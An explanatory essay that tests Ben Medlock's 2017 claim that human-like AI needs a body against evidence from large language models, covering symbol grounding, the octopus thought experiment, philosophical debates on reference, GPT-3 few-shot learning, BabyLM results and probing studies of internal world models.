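# How Ben Medlock's 2017 embodiment argument holds up against large language models

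## What did Ben Medlock argue in 2017?

Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists hold that intelligence depends on it, and that better software cannot make up for the lack of a body. Ben Medlock, a computer scientist and co-founder of the keyboard company SwiftKey, made this argument for general readers in a March 2017 essay in the online magazine Aeon, "The body is the missing link for truly intelligent machines". He wrote that human-like artificial intelligence was a long way off and that researchers had little hope of reaching it while they ignored the body.

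Within a few years the most capable AI systems were large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The early ones had no camera, microphone or limbs, so they could be used to test the forecast Medlock had made while selling next-word prediction for a living.

### Predicting the next word

Medlock earned a doctorate in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, at Cambridge in 2007. A year later he and Jon Reynolds, another Cambridge graduate, founded SwiftKey with help from a £15,000 public grant, according to UKRI's *SwiftKey saves mobile phone users 100,000 years of typing time*. Microsoft bought the company for $250 million in 2016. By then its software was on more than 300 million devices, according to the University of Cambridge's *Text prediction technology saves 100,000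 years in mobile phone typing time*. SwiftKey also worked with Intel on the communication system of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, and its software suggested his next words.

The keyboard used a language model, a system that estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it. According to Engadget's *SwiftKey's latest keyboard is powered by a neural network* (2015), the original engine was an n-gram model. It read the last two words, searched a large database and suggested the words most likely to come next. In its simplest form, such a model calculates the probability of "end" after "at the" by dividing the number of times "at the end" occurs in the data by the number of times "at the" occurs. Given "Meet you at the", the engine used only "at the" and suggested "moment", "end" and "same".

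In October 2015 SwiftKey released an experimental app that instead used a neural network, which the company had trained on millions of sentences. The network represented each word by a code, with similar codes for words that appear in similar contexts, and it used the whole sentence to make its predictions. For the same fragment it suggested "airport", "hotel" and "office". These are all places where people meet, a pattern the network had learned from sentences alone. The Next Web (2016) reported the following September that SwiftKey's main app now used the network, and that the company said the network could predict phrases absent from its training data. Medlock's essay appeared six months later.

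Large language models learn from the same task. It needs no human labelling because the next word of any document serves as the right answer, so every sentence on the internet can become training data, as the venture capital firm GV (2023) explained in a podcast. Large language models differ from keyboard models in scale and in how people use them. A keyboard offers three words for the user to choose from, whereas a large language model writes whole answers by repeatedly adding its own prediction to the text and predicting again from the longer text. Developers call the long first stage of training "pretraining" because they reuse the resulting model for many later tasks. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, could often perform a new task after being given a handful of examples along with the request, an ability researchers call few-shot learning.

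Medlock had modest expectations for word prediction. In an interview for NPR's *A Look At How Word Prediction Software Works* (2017), nine months after the essay, he said that suggesting the three words a person uses most would be right about 10 percent of the time. By also using context and statistics from many other people, SwiftKey had come to predict about a third of English words correctly, up from just under a quarter four or five years earlier. He hoped to approach 50 percent some day. For creative writing, he said, no technology came "anywhere near capturing the beauty of language".

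### The steps of the argument

Medlock opens the essay by rejecting the view that conscious thought is a layer on top of heartbeat, hunger and other bodily processes, and that engineers could copy this layer without the body. He thinks AI research went wrong by working as if this were true.

Symbolic AI, which began in the 1950s, tried to write reasoning down. Programmers gave a machine symbols for things in the world and formulas connecting them. One formula might state that a cat is an animal, and others would let the program work out whether a cat is as big as a horse. The method had some success in small artificial worlds, such as the virtual blocks that Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved around at MIT at the end of the 1960s. Real situations defeated it, because words have fuzzy edges and shift their meaning with context. (Philosophers had a further complaint, the symbol grounding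 problem: how can a symbol mean anything to a system that defines it only by other symbols?)

Machine learning replaced the hand-written formulas with statistics. Medlock credits it with beating people at Go and at recognising speech, but he objects to how it learns. A program may need millions of photographs before it recognises cats reliably, because an algorithm, Medlock writes, begins "from scratch each time". A person who thinks of a cat can imagine how it moves, how its purr sounds and how its scratch feels. She brings these sensations to any new encounter with a cat, along with a rich model of her own body in its surroundings. She therefore already has most of what she needs to solve a new problem, and can learn the rest from a few examples.

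Medlock traces the human advantage to the need to stay alive. Long before anything could think, cells were taking in information about their surroundings and holding organisms together. He quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that nature built reason from the machinery that regulates the body, as well as on top of it. Medlock suspects that human intelligence may be so flexible because our bodies have to survive in an uncertain world.

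Medlock therefore advised researchers who want human-like AI to look for ways of building algorithms that have a "long-term, embodied relationship" with the world around them. He ended with Stephen Hawking's December 2014 warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking was answering a question about his new communication system, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, and the warning made headlines. Medlock agreed that the risk deserved serious thought, but believed that anything close to human intelligence was still very far away.

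### How much he claimed

Medlock's argument is weaker than the version that often circulates, in which a system without a body can never understand anything. Other writers had come closer to that version. Tom Siegfried, in Science News' *To have a sound mind, a brain needs a body*, credited Damasio with the point that "actual intelligence requires both body and brain". Roboticists made a similar argument, and Robohub's *from disembodied bytes to robots that think and act like humans* gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-playing system Watson as examples of a "disembodied" approach and says that truly intelligent machines must also have embodied intelligence.

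When Medlock wrote of "little hope", he was judging the prospects for human-like AI. He did not say that a disembodied system could never understand a sentence, or that a machine must be alive to be intelligent. He knew of research on "inductive transfer", which reuses what a system has learned on one task to help it with another. He called it questionable, as things stood, whether this would capture anything like the richness of bodily models. His argument should therefore be judged by how near machines come to the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, and by what route, so a proof that language models understand nothing would not vindicate him, and a model's ability to write good prose is not enough to refute him.

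It is hard to tell whether he still holds this view. Medlock's online CV, *Ben Medlock*, describes SwiftKey's product as the world's first mass-market generative language model, and lists work at the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI from 2018 to 2020 and advisory work since. The Cambridge Better Futures Programme's *Ben Medlock*, its profile of him as a 2025 cohort member, mentions his wish to understand "both the opportunity and danger" of advancing AI systems. Founders Pledge's *Life On The Pledge* interviews him about his charitable giving. None of these sources discusses embodiment, and his wish to understand the dangers of AI does not show that he has changed his mind.

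### The leap from cells to minds

Medlock draws his account of what cells do from James Shapiro, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Chicago. Shapiro holds that cells alter their own DNA in response to their surroundings, which he calls natural genetic engineering, and he describes cells as making decisions based on knowledge.

Some of the underlying biology is uncontroversial. Barbara McClintock discovered in the 1940s that pieces of DNA can move within the maize genome, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1983. Immune cells in mammals rearrange their DNA to make new antibodies. Biologists disagree with Shapiro over what such facts show. He takes them as evidence against the standard account of evolution, in which mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs and natural selection sorts them. Critics, including the biochemist Laurence Moran, answer that he brings purpose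 into biology where mutation and selection already explain the facts, and that he attacks a cruder version of the standard account than the one geneticists hold. Shapiro and the physiologist Denis Noble founded a project in 2014 to promote an alternative, and as of 2023 only a very small minority of evolutionary biologists supported it.

Medlock admits that going from self-organising cells to the intelligence of brains is "a bit of a leap", but his argument doesn't need it. Even if mutations are as blind as most biologists think, natural selection has fitted bodies to their surroundings over billions of years, and each newborn child inherits the result. Medlock could therefore drop Shapiro's ideas, and with them the suggestion that cells were already intelligent in some sense, and still claim that people come to a problem well prepared.

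### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all the biology is right, the fact that human intelligence grew out of bodies doesn't show that every intelligence must arise that way. People probably first counted on their fingers, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without fingers.

Medlock's explanation for why people learn from so few examples is that they already have a model of the world. If the head start comes from that model, a system that acquired a comparable one from another source would have the same advantage, and Medlock gives no argument that a body is the only possible source. His comparison is also uneven. It sets an adult with years of experience and a long evolutionary inheritance against a program starting from scratch, whereas pretraining gives a program something like prior experience.

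A defender can retreat to the practical claim that other sources are possible in principle but none is rich enough in fact. That fits the phrase "little hope" better than a claim of impossibility does, and experiments can test it. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) challenge this version too. They see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in a more abstract space, such as language. If they are right, training a machine to move may teach it little else. They don't reject embodiment itself, but they argue that having a body is not what it means to be embodied, so a robot could have limbs and gain nothing from them.

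### What there is to test

Four claims in the essay can be set against what happened afterwards:

1. Machine-learning systems start each new task from scratch.
2. Learning transferred between tasks will not match the rich models that people get from their bodies.
3. Human-level AI is very far off.
4. Reaching it takes a body, or at least a lasting embodied relationship with an environment.

Medlock's forecast and his claim about the body can fail separately. If engineers had quickly built human-level AI from robots that learned as children do, he would have been wrong about the timing but right about the body. His forecast has no date, so only a large miss could settle it. A single human-level AI without a body would refute his claim about the body, but no number of failed attempts to build one would prove it, because the next attempt might work.

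A good deal then hangs on the word "disembodied", which people apply to quite different systems.

| Case | What the system deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Written language | GPT-3 |
| Text with images | Language along with pictures, and sometimes sound or video | A multimodal model that answers questions about a photograph |
| Digital action | Files, websites and programs that respond to what it does | A software agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages |
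| Robot body | A physical place, through cameras and motors | A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements |
| Living body | The physical world, plus needs it must meet to stay alive | A cat, or a person |

A software agent working on a large program has a continuing relationship with an environment that responds to its actions, but it has no body in the ordinary sense. A robot has a body, but it can run out of power and restart with nothing lost. Medlock's advice to researchers would seem to allow for robots, since he asks only for "some kind of" embodied relationship. His suspicion about survival points to the last row of the table, where none of the listed machines belongs. Other believers in embodiment disagree on the same point. The Philosopher's *artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction*, an interview on theories of the embodied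 mind, uses the term "real meat" embodiment for the strict position that no artificial body can replace a proper living one. The interviewee grants that not every proponent of embodiment would go so far.

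## Can a system learn what words mean from text alone?

One reason to think intelligence needs a body is that words seem to get their meaning from what people have seen, touched and done. This reason fails if text alone can supply that meaning. The best-known reason to doubt that text can do so is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990.

### The Chinese dictionary

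Someone who knew no language and tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese would look up a word and find only a string of unknown characters. Looking those up would lead to more of the same. The learner could memorise the whole dictionary, and know exactly which strings follow which, without finding out that one of those strings stands for horses.

Harnad aimed this example at symbolic AI. A program's symbols may mean something to the people who use it, but those people supply the meaning. He thought combining symbols with neural networks could solve the problem by connecting the symbols to perception. Large language models are neural networks, but the early ones had no perception. They represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that Harnad's question returns in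 a new form because these vectors come from text alone.

### The octopus test

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller turned the problem into an argument about language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, claimed that form alone cannot teach a system meaning, even in principle. By form they mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about, and it concerns something outside language. They define meaning as a relation between the two:

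M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, and M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to evoke i. For example, M includes "Open the window!" paired with the wish that the listener open the window, but not the same words paired with a wish to know the time. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i. Listeners use the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses, and what they know about the situation. If someone says a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", the situation helps listeners work out that she means a pose with one hand inside the coat.

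A model that learns by predicting text is trained on many expressions (e) but never on the communicative intents (i) paired with them. Bender and Koller conclude that more text would not help, because it would still lack the intents.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. A and B, who both speak English, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

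O passes as B in small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for an opinion. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot try the design. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that when A wrote in similar terms. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Later an angry bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O has no idea what she is talking about and would fail the test. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message, one of its answers included advice to punch the bear and run to the store.

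Bender and Koller give two more examples to show what is missing from the training data. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and must then run a program. The meaning of a Java program, on their definition, is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs, and the code by itself doesn't include the outputs. In the other, a model gets English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link them, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are unfair, because the training data lacks the information the models would need to pass.

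### A gap in the data

Bender and Koller's argument differs from Medlock's. Their octopus has a body and a life to preserve, but it still fails to learn what the words on the cable mean, because nothing in its experience is linked to them. Their example of unlinked photographs makes the same point about sight. They locate the problem in the training data, so captioned pictures might help, as might dialogues that record whether a speaker got what she wanted, and neither requires a living body.

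Interaction appears to matter a great deal when children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a screen. Children seem to need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. These studies are good evidence about children, but they can't show that a machine with vastly more text must learn in the same way.

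Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. It does not cover a model further trained on reading-comprehension questions, for example, because the correct answers carry information beyond form. They also accept a correction about Java. Public code contains unit tests, where a programmer states what a function should return for a given input, and a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have what they call "partial grounding".

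Most current models therefore fall outside the claim. Developers train them on images paired with text and on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also have models run the programs they write and learn from the results, which supplies the input–output pairs missing from the Java example. The 2020 argument therefore doesn't rule out current chatbots learning meaning, and their abilities don't refute it. Bender and Koller accept that added data could teach meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. GPT-3 is a much better test of the argument because it was trained on text alone.

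### Would the octopus fail?

The blogger Gwern Branwen tried the octopus story on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some rewording of the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Whether this counts against Bender and Koller depends on what they were claiming. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael (2020) separates two readings of their claim.

On the behavioural reading, any system that has learned only from text will eventually reveal its lack of understanding in some conversation. Koller accepted a summary much like this in an online discussion of the paper. But the claim doesn't specify which conversation or when, so a model could pass many tests without refuting it. The other reading concerns what meaning is. If meaning is a relation between language and something else, fluent talk doesn't prove that a system has it, and the octopus only illustrates what the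 data leave out. Michael thinks Branwen's experiment doesn't address this point, since recalling published advice about bears is not the same as inventing a plan for someone in danger.

Michael has a better objection to the behavioural claim. Statistical methods often recover unobserved causes, so meaning may be learnable from text even if the text does not contain it. Suppose O has worked out from conversation where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of these words refers to. O then comes ashore, and A shows it what light, warm and vivid look like. O can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

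Bender granted in the same discussion that a small "toe hold" in the world, combined with the patterns in language, could in principle take a learner a long way. The question then becomes how large the toehold must be. Michael suspects that it could be tiny, and gives the unit tests as an example. A model that has to predict what comes after "assertEquals(f(x)," already has the task of working out f(x), without a developer telling it that unit tests are special. He cautions that programmers choose which cases to test, so a learner that only watches may mistake their habits for the rules of Java. It may need to run its own experiments to tell the two apart.

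### Does meaning need a link to the world?

Bender and Koller assume that meaning connects language to something outside it. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill reject this assumption. They note that people understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which could not have one. They also argue that a country could print postage stamps on clear glass, or make them larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because you pay for one and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept depends on how it relates to payment, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role. The equation f = m · a works similarly, since it relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them.

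Text could teach such relations because human concepts shaped the text. The authors compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They concede that the octopus could not pick out a coconut, and treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. They also accept that acting in the world and perceiving surroundings like ours may give a machine the richest understanding of language. A moderate supporter of embodiment could agree with almost all of this.

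The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues Jia and Tohmé grant in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that models contain systematic relations between representations. But they argue that in people those relations rest on bodily experience and social practice, so a copy of the relations would lack that support. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly holds that even theories that base meaning on inference need some interaction with the world. These arguments are more convincing for "coconut" than for "prime number" or "quark", two of the concepts that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as having no direct grounding in perception.

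### Borrowed reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that words need a link to the world, but that each speaker doesn't have to make it. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks mean nothing. Luke, a student who has read one mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, texts the same words to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano even though his only real belief about the man is wrong.

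Luke's word refers because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The argument draws on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that reference depends more on a word's history than on what the speaker knows. Putnam's example was a person who can't tell an elm from a beech but still means beeches by "beech". A language model's training text has the same history as Luke's sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that lack of contact with the world doesn't rule out reference, and they leave open the question they think matters, which is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers.

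They also point out that their question, whether a model's words refer, is narrower than Bender and Koller's, which is whether a model can learn what words refer to. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second, as in the beech example.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye object that a word's history leaves too much about its meaning undecided. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must settle which kind of bat her sentence is about. They argue that a language model has no intentions of the right kind, so nothing settles what its sentences mean. Mandelkern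 and Linzen had anticipated a demand for intentions. They reply that a speaker may need only an implicit intention to use a word as others do, and warn against asking more of a model than of a child. Whether models have even that much is a hard question in the philosophy of mind. It has little bearing on what the models can do, though, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from meaningless output.

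Coelho Mollo and Millière ask when a language model's internal states are about the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including sensorimotor grounding, a link to perception and movement, and referential grounding, a link to the thing represented. They argue that Harnad's problem concerns only referential grounding. On their view, a state is referentially grounded when it has the right causal and historical relations to the world. They think human feedback can create these relations because it gives a model's states a function that involves the world, whereas pretraining mostly rewards matching text. They conclude that neither a body nor images are necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. They do not claim that a model with grounded states would understand anything.

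### Three recent positions

Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, still says that language models do not understand, because they lack direct sensorimotor grounding. He distinguishes a Turing test of conversation from one that also covers everything a person can do with objects in the world. Only a robot could take the second test. Yet he admits that he is surprised by what the models can do, and says that nobody understands how they do it. He suspects that language may contain regularities that appear only at enormous scale, and that verbal definitions depend on the experience of the people who wrote them.

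Floridi and colleagues base their argument on that dependence. In their diagram, people can reach claims about the world through texts or through experience. A language model has only texts, and a human reader has to interpret its output. The model therefore circumvents the grounding problem by using words that people have already grounded. Floridi and colleagues apply the same conclusion to images, robots and human feedback, because they consider a camera file or a sensor reading another representation, not an experience of the world. The diagram includes this assumption but cannot prove it. A critic may ask why light on a camera sensor yields only a representation when light on a retina yields contact with the world. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is continuous and tied to action and social life, and they acknowledge that it is contentious whether a much better robot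 could qualify.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) starts from much the same facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. "Mountain" and "trail" occur together in text because people meet mountains and trails together and then write about them. The pattern in the words therefore has a cause in the world, and Ramidi and Scharp propose that grounding requires only the right patterns, caused in the right way. In both papers, a model inherits its connection to the world from human writers. They differ over whether that connection is enough for grounding.

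Ramidi and Scharp also present evidence relevant to the unlinked photographs. Schnaus and colleagues took networks trained separately on images and text, and matched words to pictures by comparing the distances between items in each network. On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, the method labelled 51.1 percent correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. Bender and Koller had treated their own version of this task as impossible. Naming ten categories is much easier than answering questions about a photograph, and Ramidi and Scharp warn that shared mathematical methods may make different networks look more alike than they are. Still, the result suggests that text alone contains some of the information needed to connect it with pictures.

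### What an experiment could settle

Researchers have been divided on the general question. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book-length review, reports that about half of the language-processing specialists in a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also cites Ellie Pavlick's view that the way forward is to study what the models represent.

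Experiments can measure the toehold. Ramidi and Scharp describe one in which a simulated learner saw some correct pairs of words and images, then had to match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80 percent of the time when it knew 21 concepts, and about 90 percent when it knew 83. Similar experiments could measure how much of Java a model learns from unit tests, or whether human feedback makes a model's internal states follow the facts more closely. The behavioural claim about the octopus is harder to test because it doesn't limit the conversation's length, but specifying a task and using a text-only model would make it testable.

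Experiments cannot settle whether a concept's role counts as meaning when nothing ties the concept to an object, or whether reference borrowed from other speakers is real reference. They also cannot show whether a machine meets the demand that a speaker have intentions, unless philosophers first agree on what would count as evidence. Two people could therefore accept every result about a model and still disagree on whether its sentences mean anything. Medlock's forecast was about what machines would be able to do, so it depends on the questions that experiments can answer.

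## What did language models learn about the world without a body?

Medlock wrote that machine-learning systems start each task from scratch, which was a fair description of most systems in 2017. Three years later, OpenAI built GPT-3, which did not have to start from scratch on each task. GPT-3 learned from text alone, so it also offers a first look at how far learning without a body could go.

### A head start from text

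GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers of earlier models usually pretrained a network and then trained it again for each task on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped this second stage and left the parameters unchanged. They put worked examples into the prompt, usually between 10 and 100, added a new case and let the model continue the text. To get a translation, they could list English phrases with their French versions and end with an untranslated English phrase, so that the most likely continuation was its French version. All the task information they gave the model at that point had to fit into a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 1,400 words.

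With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 100 percent on two-digit addition and 80.2 percent on three-digit addition, but only about 25 percent on four-digit addition and 10 percent on five-digit addition. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling memorised answers.

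GPT-3's developers also tested it on invented words. To show the format, a person defined a "whatpu" as a small furry animal and wrote a sentence about it. GPT-3 then wrote sentences for five more invented words, given one definition of each. Told that a "Burringo" is a car with very fast acceleration, it wrote about one in the family garage that the father drives to work. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", after which everyone went outside and ate ice cream. The spelling is odd, but the sentence could describe a toy sword fight.

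The made-up word "Burringo" was new to GPT-3, but the model's training data included many sentences about cars, garages and fathers going to work. Pretraining filled the role that Medlock assigned to evolution and the body, because most of the learning happened before the new problem arrived.

Brown and colleagues could not say how much the model learns from the prompt and how much it only recognises from pretraining. It must have learned to translate during pretraining. But when they asked it to remove stray punctuation from inside words, it succeeded 8 percent of the time with instructions alone, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with many, so it did learn something from the examples. Either way, the distinction gives Medlock's argument little support, because on his account people also bring most of what they need to a new problem.

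Medlock's argument fits better with a weakness that Brown and colleagues noticed in GPT-3, which had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. This was an informal observation, and the model did well on a standard test of physical common sense. But like Medlock, they thought a model without video or physical interaction lacks a lot of context about the world.

### How much text it took

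GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words at 0.7 words per token. A 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), so GPT-3 had some 2,000 times as many. The same paper puts the training data of Llama 3, a later model from Meta, at about 15 trillion tokens, which is around 100,000 times the child's total when converted to words. A model can use a new word after one definition, but only after training on far more text than a child encounters, so Medlock's complaint about the millions of cat photographs still applies to that training.

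The comparison with a child is debatable. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, mentions the suggestion that pretraining resembles evolution more than childhood, but says she knows of no relevant experiments. If the suggestion is right, the comparison should include what a child inherits genetically as well as her 100 million words. A proponent of embodiment would answer that the word count leaves out everything the child has seen and handled, and that this experience is why she needs so few words. Brown and colleagues themselves thought that grounding in the physical world might make pretraining more efficient.

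The yearly BabyLM Challenge tests what a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters, limiting entrants to 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a grammar test, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a nearly identical pair. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, every entry scored below humans.

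Few-shot learning hardly appeared. The organisers had hoped to test entries by prompting them, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for the ability to develop robustly. They cite research which found that the parts of a network needed for few-shot learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least 17 times as much language as the 13-year-old has encountered, yet she can learn a new word from one definition.

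Adding pictures has not closed the gap so far. The 2025 round had a track for models trained on text and captioned images, but its only entry scored below the organisers' own baseline models. This is weak evidence against the value of sight, because the organisers think the way they supplied the images may have held models back.

Scores continue to rise. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes a model that led the multilingual track of the 2026 challenge when its makers submitted it, 11 points above the baseline. They had used an existing large language model to condense the training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Their small model read little, but it read material prepared by a model that had read an enormous amount. (A child, admittedly, also learns from people who can already talk.)

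### A board inside the network

Test scores can't easily settle claims about "rich models" of the world. A system might do well by storing many word patterns, or by building a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Pavlick argues that a system's successes and failures reveal little about its competence until researchers know what goes on inside it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the inside of Othello-GPT, a small network that had learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip many discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Othello-GPT was trained only on such lists, to predict a legal next move. Its training data didn't include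 any description of the board, such as the fact that square C4 lies below B4.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that opens at C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 percent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

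They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26 percent of the time. This comparison matters because a probe also learns, and a powerful one might reconstruct the board by itself from traces of the moves. If it had, it should have done nearly as well on the untrained network.

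A simpler linear probe, which can only weigh and add the activity, always had an error rate of at least 20 percent, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a complicated form. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simple form in the same network by testing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

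A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the board inside the network and watched what happened to its moves. They changed the internal activity x in small steps:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board that the probe reads, B′ is the same board with one square altered, L measures the mismatch between them, and α sets the size of each step. The steps push the activity towards a state that the probe reads as B′. Li and colleagues repeated the edit in several layers, because later layers could otherwise use the old board, and then let the network predict.

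If the network uses its internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on B′. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were checked against the altered boards. It also followed the edited board in another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and that its training data therefore could not have contained. The averages there were 0.06 and 2.59.

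Learning to predict sequences can therefore produce a model of the situation behind them, even without eyes or hands. This challenges the view that the octopus on its cable could learn only which strings follow which. However, Othello is an unusually easy case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas ordinary writing leaves out most of what was happening when someone wrote it.

### A map made from names

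Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried something similar with real language. They gave the names of nearly 40,000 places to Llama-2, an earlier Meta model, and recorded its internal activity after each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from that activity, and tested it on places left out of the probe's training. They report the results as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

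The largest version of Llama-2 scored 0.911 on places around the world and 0.864 on places in the United States. It also scored 0.835 on the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.359 on schools, churches and other sites in New York City.

The probe might have succeeded even if the model represented only which country each place was in, because the probe could learn where the countries are and put every town in the middle of its own. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data and tested the probes on those countries. Error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout of the world, and that the probe has to memorise how to convert it into human coordinates.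 They also found individual neurons that respond to location or date, and used simple interventions to check that the model relies on them.

Gurnee and Tegmark do not claim to have found a full causal model of the world. A map shows where the Caspian Sea is, but doesn't predict what would happen if you dammed a river that feeds it. The experiment is also a poor test of Medlock's view, because people mostly learn such locations from maps and books too, whereas his example was the feel of a cat's scratch. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the low score on New York sites to how little people write about them, though it could also be a sign that the model does worst where walking around would help most.

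### Good directions from a bad map

A model can also perform well without a coherent world model. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through New York. The networks gave good directions, including for start and destination pairs absent from the training data, but their routes implied an incoherent street map.

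This is possible because many crossings allow the same turns, so a network can name a legal next turn without tracking which crossing it has reached. Vafa and colleagues devised a harder test. If two routes end at the same crossing, any journey that can continue one can also continue the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. A network trained on random walks scored 100 percent when the test covered only the next turn, but 50 percent on the full version, which covers longer continuations.

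They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version that had learned from random games still produced nearly perfect games when the researchers replaced its chosen moves with other legal moves. The version that had learned from championship games failed immediately under the same treatment. Yet Li and colleagues had read the board from this second network with an error as low as 9.4 percent, so a network can fail this test even when a probe reads the board from it fairly well. The championship network had learned from far fewer games, about 112,000 against 20 million, and experts presumably avoid many of the positions that random play reaches. People also choose what to write down and skip what seems obvious, which may leave similar gaps in a language model.

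Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well but did not apply Newton's law when they adapted it to new problems about the forces involved. Accurate prediction without the law is not surprising, since Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. But good predictions are therefore not enough to show that a model has learned how something works.

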